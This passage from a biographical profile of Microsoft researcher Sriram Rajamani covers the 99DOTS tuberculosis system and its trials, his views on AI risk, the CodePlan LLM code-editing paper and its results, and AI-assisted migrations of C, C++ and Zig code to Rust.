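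The lab also tried to strengthen Indian universities. Its researchers taught courses and helped supervise PhD students. Because few Indian students could get money to travel to conferences, the lab helped bring conferences to India. Rajamani co-founded two regular events. At the Mysore Park workshops, a small group discusses one topic for four or five days. The Innovations in Software Engineering Conference (ISEC) is an annual meeting run with the Indian branch of an ACM group.

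### Frugal innovation and 99DOTS

Rajamani grew up in villages without electricity, where his father worked for the government's agricultural department. He uses the term "frugal innovation" for technology that treats cost as central to the design, and he thinks that a system that can cope with India's weak connections and tight budgets should work almost anywhere. He also argues that technology should amplify people's abilities rather than replace them, because skilled people are scarce. The lab's HAMS project, which uses a smartphone to monitor drivers, fits this argument awkwardly, because by 2020 the city of Dehradun was using it to run driving tests without an examiner in the car.

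Bill Thies and Andrew Cross started 99DOTS, a system for tuberculosis patients, at Microsoft Research India. Patients have to take medicine for about six months, and those who stop early risk developing a drug-resistant form of the disease. Traditionally, a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. This takes a lot of time for both, and *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementing a Digital Adherence Technology for Tuberculosis Treatment* (2023) notes that there is little evidence this approach improves results.

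99DOTS pill packs hide a phone number behind each dose, which the patient can't see or guess until they push out the pill. The patient then calls the number for free from any phone, and a computer records the dose. Health workers see a list of patients who haven't called and can focus on them. Call records are only indirect evidence of whether patients took their pills, because a patient can push out a pill without swallowing it, or swallow it and forget to call.

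India began using 99DOTS in 2015, before Rajamani became director, so he oversaw and promoted a project that others had created. The lab spun it off into an organization called Everwell, which had about 20 employees in early 2020. The system had served over 200,000 patients by 2019. It later reached more than 500,000 people in India and spread to seven other countries, according to *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes* (2023).

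Rajamani says that researchers should rigorously test whether tools like 99DOTS make a difference, rather than build a "shiny object" for fun. But 99DOTS had already monitored over 150,000 patients when *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS* (2020) reported that there was still too little data on whether digital tools of this kind measured doses accurately or improved treatment.

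A randomized trial in Uganda tested the effect of 99DOTS on tuberculosis treatment, mainly by measuring whether patients completed it. All 18 health facilities began with their usual supervision, then switched to 99DOTS in consecutive months, in random order. The trial covered 1,913 patients, 1,022 before the switch and 891 after it. *Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* reports that 463 of the 891, or 52%, enrolled in 99DOTS. Because nearly half never enrolled, comparing everyone treated before and after the switch would understate any benefit to those who did.

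A second study, *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*, followed 462 of the enrolled patients and raised doubts about the accuracy of the calls. The typical patient had called in only 58.4% of doses, but the figure rose to 99.4% when the researchers added doses that health workers had confirmed. Either patients were taking many pills without calling, or health workers were recording some doses that patients hadn't taken. If the health workers were right, the list of patients to follow up included many who didn't need follow-up. Patients also called less as treatment went on, and those with HIV called less than the others (50.6% of doses, compared with 63.7%).

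Rajamani also describes a failure that the lab caught early. Indrani Medhi-Thies and her colleagues built a website to help people such as cooks and drivers find work. Many of them couldn't read, so the site used only pictures. The team put a computer in a slum near the lab, but nobody used the site. Medhi-Thies realized that people had no idea what it was for. Her team filmed a short drama, acted by lab staff, in which a couple advertises for domestic help and a woman finds the job through the computer. They ran it as a screen saver, and Rajamani says that use "skyrocketed", though he gives no numbers. Medhi-Thies concluded that pictures weren't enough, because people who had never seen a job site also needed to learn what one could do for them.

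## AI-assisted programming and his views on AI risk

Rajamani's fullest public statement on the dangers of AI comes from the same January 2020 interview on the Microsoft Research Podcast. The host asked whether anything about AI kept him up at night. He said that some people expect an AI like the Terminator to "come back and kill all of us", but that he didn't believe it and knew "we are very far away from that". As someone who works on software reliability, he was more worried that technologists would overestimate what AI can do and "deploy it before it is ready".

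He also worried that AI trained on unrepresentative data can make decisions that amplify human biases, and that companies were investing in speech and language tools for English and German because those markets are profitable. A person who can't read could use a computer by talking to it, but only if it supports their language. By his count, India has about 150 languages with at least 100,000 speakers each, and about 1,500 including smaller ones.

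### How the 2020 view has aged

Rajamani had changed his mind about AI before. In *What is machine learning and AI revolution?*, an interview probably from 2017, Peermohamed and Krishnan introduce him as someone who had never believed machines could become intelligent but was now "a true believer".

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code and can write both, surprised him again. In 2023 he told Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* that he and his colleagues had gone through something like the stages of grief. He had been building custom AI models for programming tools, and GPT-4 and similar models made them unnecessary. Colleagues who had spent years on DoWhy, a tool for working out cause and effect, found that LLMs could do some of the same tasks. He also said scientists' understanding of these models was "largely empirical", with no deep theory behind it.

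Rajamani's only reason for dismissing the Terminator scenario was that such an AI was far away, and progress since 2020 has badly weakened that argument. In 2020, no AI could write a large program from instructions. In 2026, AI agents translated a program of half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days. This doesn't show that an AI would turn on people, which also depends on its goals and how well people can control it.

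His worry about deploying AI too early has held up better, because it applies to both weak and powerful systems. It also overlaps with the fear he rejected, since a company that releases a powerful AI it can't control has deployed it before it is ready.

Whether Rajamani still holds his 2020 view is unknown. The 2023 conversation didn't cover catastrophic risk. Forbes India published a video interview with him in June 2024, *Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research on AI and deep tech in India* (2024), but its description mentions only local uses of AI, how the models work and lessons from the lab.

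### Languages

He also said in 2023 that each new GPT model handled India's 22 officially recognized languages better than the last, but that custom models were still ahead, especially for languages with little training data. His colleagues were measuring the gap with MEGA, a benchmark that tests models on various tasks in many languages. They could also predict how much more data a language needed to catch up with English. Some of that data can come from related languages, because a model that learns one language also gets better at others with similar grammar and meaning. Karya, a company that grew out of the lab, pays rural people to contribute data.

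Rajamani's main example of progress was a chatbot for farmers. Pratyush Kumar, a researcher at the lab, built it with models from AI4Bhārat, a center at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. When a farmer asks in Hindi about a government program, the software transcribes the question, translates it into English and passes it to a GPT model that has information about the program. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the demonstration a "mic drop moment".

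Rajamani said the bot held a sensible conversation, but he gave no figures on its accuracy. By his own standard in 2020, such figures would matter a lot, since a farmer could lose money if the bot was wrong about who qualifies for a benefit.

### CodePlan

Rajamani's technical answer to unreliable AI code is to combine LLMs with the kinds of tools he had worked on since Berkeley. In 2023 he said that coding assistants could suggest changes to the file a programmer had open, but he wanted to make one change across an entire code base, such as Windows. An LLM couldn't do this alone, because 100 million lines of code were more text than it could process at once.

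Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, tried this on a much smaller scale. Rajamani was one of the nine authors, all from the Bangalore lab. Their example is a program that uses a library for complex numbers. The library's function `create_complex` used to return a pair of numbers, but a new version returns an object with named parts. In outline, two functions in the program look like this:

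```
func:     c = create_complex(a, b);  return c with a timestamp
process:  c = func(a, b);  print c[0][0] and c[0][1]
```

The programmer describes the library's change and asks an LLM to update the program. The LLM correctly rewrites `func`, which now returns the new kind of object. But `process` still treats the result as a pair, so the program no longer builds. A search for calls to the library would not find this problem, because `process` never calls the library directly.

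CodePlan builds a dependency graph of the program by static analysis and uses it to find `process`. The nodes are blocks of code, such as methods and classes. The links are relations between blocks, such as one method calling another or one class inheriting from another.

After each edit, CodePlan compares the old code with the new and works out what else the change might affect. If the edit changed only the body of a method and no data visible to its callers, no other code needs attention. If it changed what the method takes in or returns, every caller may need an edit, as may any related class that has its own version of the method.

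The plan starts with the edits the programmer asked for. For each edit, CodePlan gives the LLM the block to change, an outline of the surrounding class, related code, and the earlier edits that made this one necessary. It puts the LLM's answer into the program, updates the graph, and adds any newly affected blocks to the plan. In the example, it adds `process`, and the LLM changes the last line to read `c.real` and `c.imag`. The LLM can also reply that a block needs no change.

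When no edits are left, CodePlan runs a validity check. The team used the compiler for C# programs and the type checker Pyright for Python programs, but the method also allows tests or a verification tool. If the check finds errors, the next round starts with edits to fix them. SLAM, the driver checker, has a similar loop, but it refines its model of the program after a false alarm, whereas CodePlan changes the program itself after an error.

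The researchers tested CodePlan with GPT-4 on six code repositories. For comparison, they gave the same LLM the same kind of context but let error messages from the compiler or Pyright decide where it should edit. They counted how many of the blocks that developers had changed each method failed to edit:

| Repository | Lines of code | Blocks to edit | Missed by CodePlan | Missed using error messages |
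|---|---|---|---|---|
| C#, internal 1 | 8,853 | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| C#, internal 2 | 16,476 | 438 | 0 | 101 |
| C#, public | 8,868 | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| Python 1 | 3,883 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Python 2 | 20,413 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Python 3 | 1,874 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

CodePlan passed the validity check on five of the six repositories, and the comparison method passed on none. The two internal projects needed a second round because the LLM's first edits left four build errors in one and six in the other. On the first Python project, where CodePlan failed the check, Pyright on a stricter setting found as many of the blocks as CodePlan did.

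Error messages were a poor guide to what needed changing. In the second Python project, the first edit gave a method a new argument with a default value. All the old calls still worked, so Pyright reported no errors and the comparison method made no further edits. A compiler can also report an error in the wrong place. If a programmer changes a subclass's version of a method so that it no longer matches the parent class's version, the compiler reports the error in the subclass, and an LLM that tries to fix it there may undo the change.

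The team also replaced GPT-4 with Coeditor, a model trained specifically to edit code. With CodePlan choosing where to edit, Coeditor changed 21 of the 25 blocks in the three Python projects, compared with 23 for GPT-4. None of the projects passed with Coeditor, which showed that CodePlan also needed a model that could write the right edits.

The experiments covered only six repositories, and the largest had about 20,000 lines of code, far fewer than the 100 million Rajamani had in mind. A successful build is also much weaker evidence than a pass from SLAM, because a program can build and still do the wrong thing. In the experiments, the researchers could compare CodePlan's results with changes developers had already made, but someone using it on a new task would have no existing changes to compare against.

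CodePlan is now mainly of historical interest. Current coding agents can search a repository, run the build and the tests, and decide for themselves what to edit next. Researchers have also moved on to translating whole projects between programming languages, as in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025). Rust is popular for this because its compiler prevents many memory errors common in C and C++. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) uses specifications to guide the translation, and *Req2Rust* (2026) uses requirements. Both approaches are similar to Rajamani's 2007 argument that software should include a record of its purpose.

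### The Future of Scalable Software Engineering group

In June 2024 Rajamani moved to a new leadership role at Microsoft Research, focused on improving the productivity of large software teams by combining LLMs with static analysis, testing and verification. The 2023 podcast introduced him as a Distinguished Scientist, and according to Forbes India he was a Corporate Vice President by the end of June 2024, so the promotion probably came in 2023 or the first half of 2024.

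By May 2026, the staff page of Microsoft Research India listed him under FoSSE (Future of Scalable Software Engineering). The page listed eight people in the group without identifying a leader. Three of the others, Ramakrishna Bairi, Vageesh D C and Arun Iyer, had worked on CodePlan with him. Another three, Pantazis Deligiannis, Akash Lal and Aseem Rastogi, had written a paper on using LLMs to fix Rust compilation errors, which *SpeC2Rust* cites. All eight also appear on the lab's page for *AI-Driven Software Engineering*, a project it now lists as finished.

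FoSSE's purpose is to use AI to modernize very large programs "with high quality", according to a Microsoft job advertisement online in March 2026. The work included translating code and moving it to new platforms. Applicants needed experience with static analysis or testing that they could combine with coding agents, an approach Rajamani described in 2024.

### Hunt's goal and the Bun rewrite

The group attracted wide attention on December 20, 2025, when Galen Hunt, a Distinguished Engineer in FoSSE, advertised a job on LinkedIn. Hunt said his goal was to remove all C and C++ code at Microsoft by 2030. The team's guiding target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Hunt said the team had already built a system that maps source code as a graph and uses algorithms to guide AI agents as they edit it. The system sounds a lot like CodePlan on a larger scale, although Hunt didn't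 mention it.

Some news reports treated this as company policy. ITPro's *1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code* opened by saying Microsoft planned to replace its C and C++ code within five years. Windows Central's *My goal is to eliminate every line of C and C++* (2025) originally said that AI would help overhaul code across Windows, and added a correction on December 24. By then Hunt had updated the post to say that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI. The team's work was a research project on moving code between languages, and Rust was not necessarily the final choice.

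Arie van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, reproduced both versions of the post in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*. He admired the ambition but thought it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines of code within months. He wanted organizations to first separate their systems into parts, work out what each part should do, and build thorough tests. They should also be able to run old and new versions side by side and compare results. He thought Microsoft was probably in a good position to do this, but was much less hopeful about the old systems that handle taxes and social security.

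About seven months later, a project outside Microsoft showed that Hunt's pace was possible. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used AI to translate Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes his count of 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite them by hand. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days with AI agents. That rate is equivalent to about 1.5 million lines in a 30-day month.

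The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, or 31 cents a line, according to figures in a post by Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the new version since June 2026. It then started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which is a good result for a rewrite.

Bun was a favorable case for an AI-assisted port. Sumner had started the project and knew the code, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model he used. Botmonster Tech says that a port like this depends on good tests. Microsoft's largest C and C++ systems are many times bigger than Bun, and many people have worked on them over decades.

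A project at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, went more slowly. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of Rust and would not have been affordable before AI agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks, which works out to roughly 240,000 lines a month. The developers released new versions throughout, and people reviewed the work. Windows still keeps its C code and adds Rust alongside it.

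Moving to Rust also leaves many bugs untouched. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced some of its basic tools with Rust versions, and Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for them. None involved memory errors, which Rust is designed to prevent, but its compiler can't check whether a program does what people want.

Rajamani raised a related problem in 2023. Someone who can't program can ask an LLM for a Python program, but if it doesn't work, they have to debug code they don't understand. He wanted the AI to explain in ordinary language how it interpreted the request, so that the person could try the program and correct it without reading Python. Another Microsoft project, *Trusted AI Assisted Programming*, is working on turning informal requirements into formal specifications, which software can check the code against.
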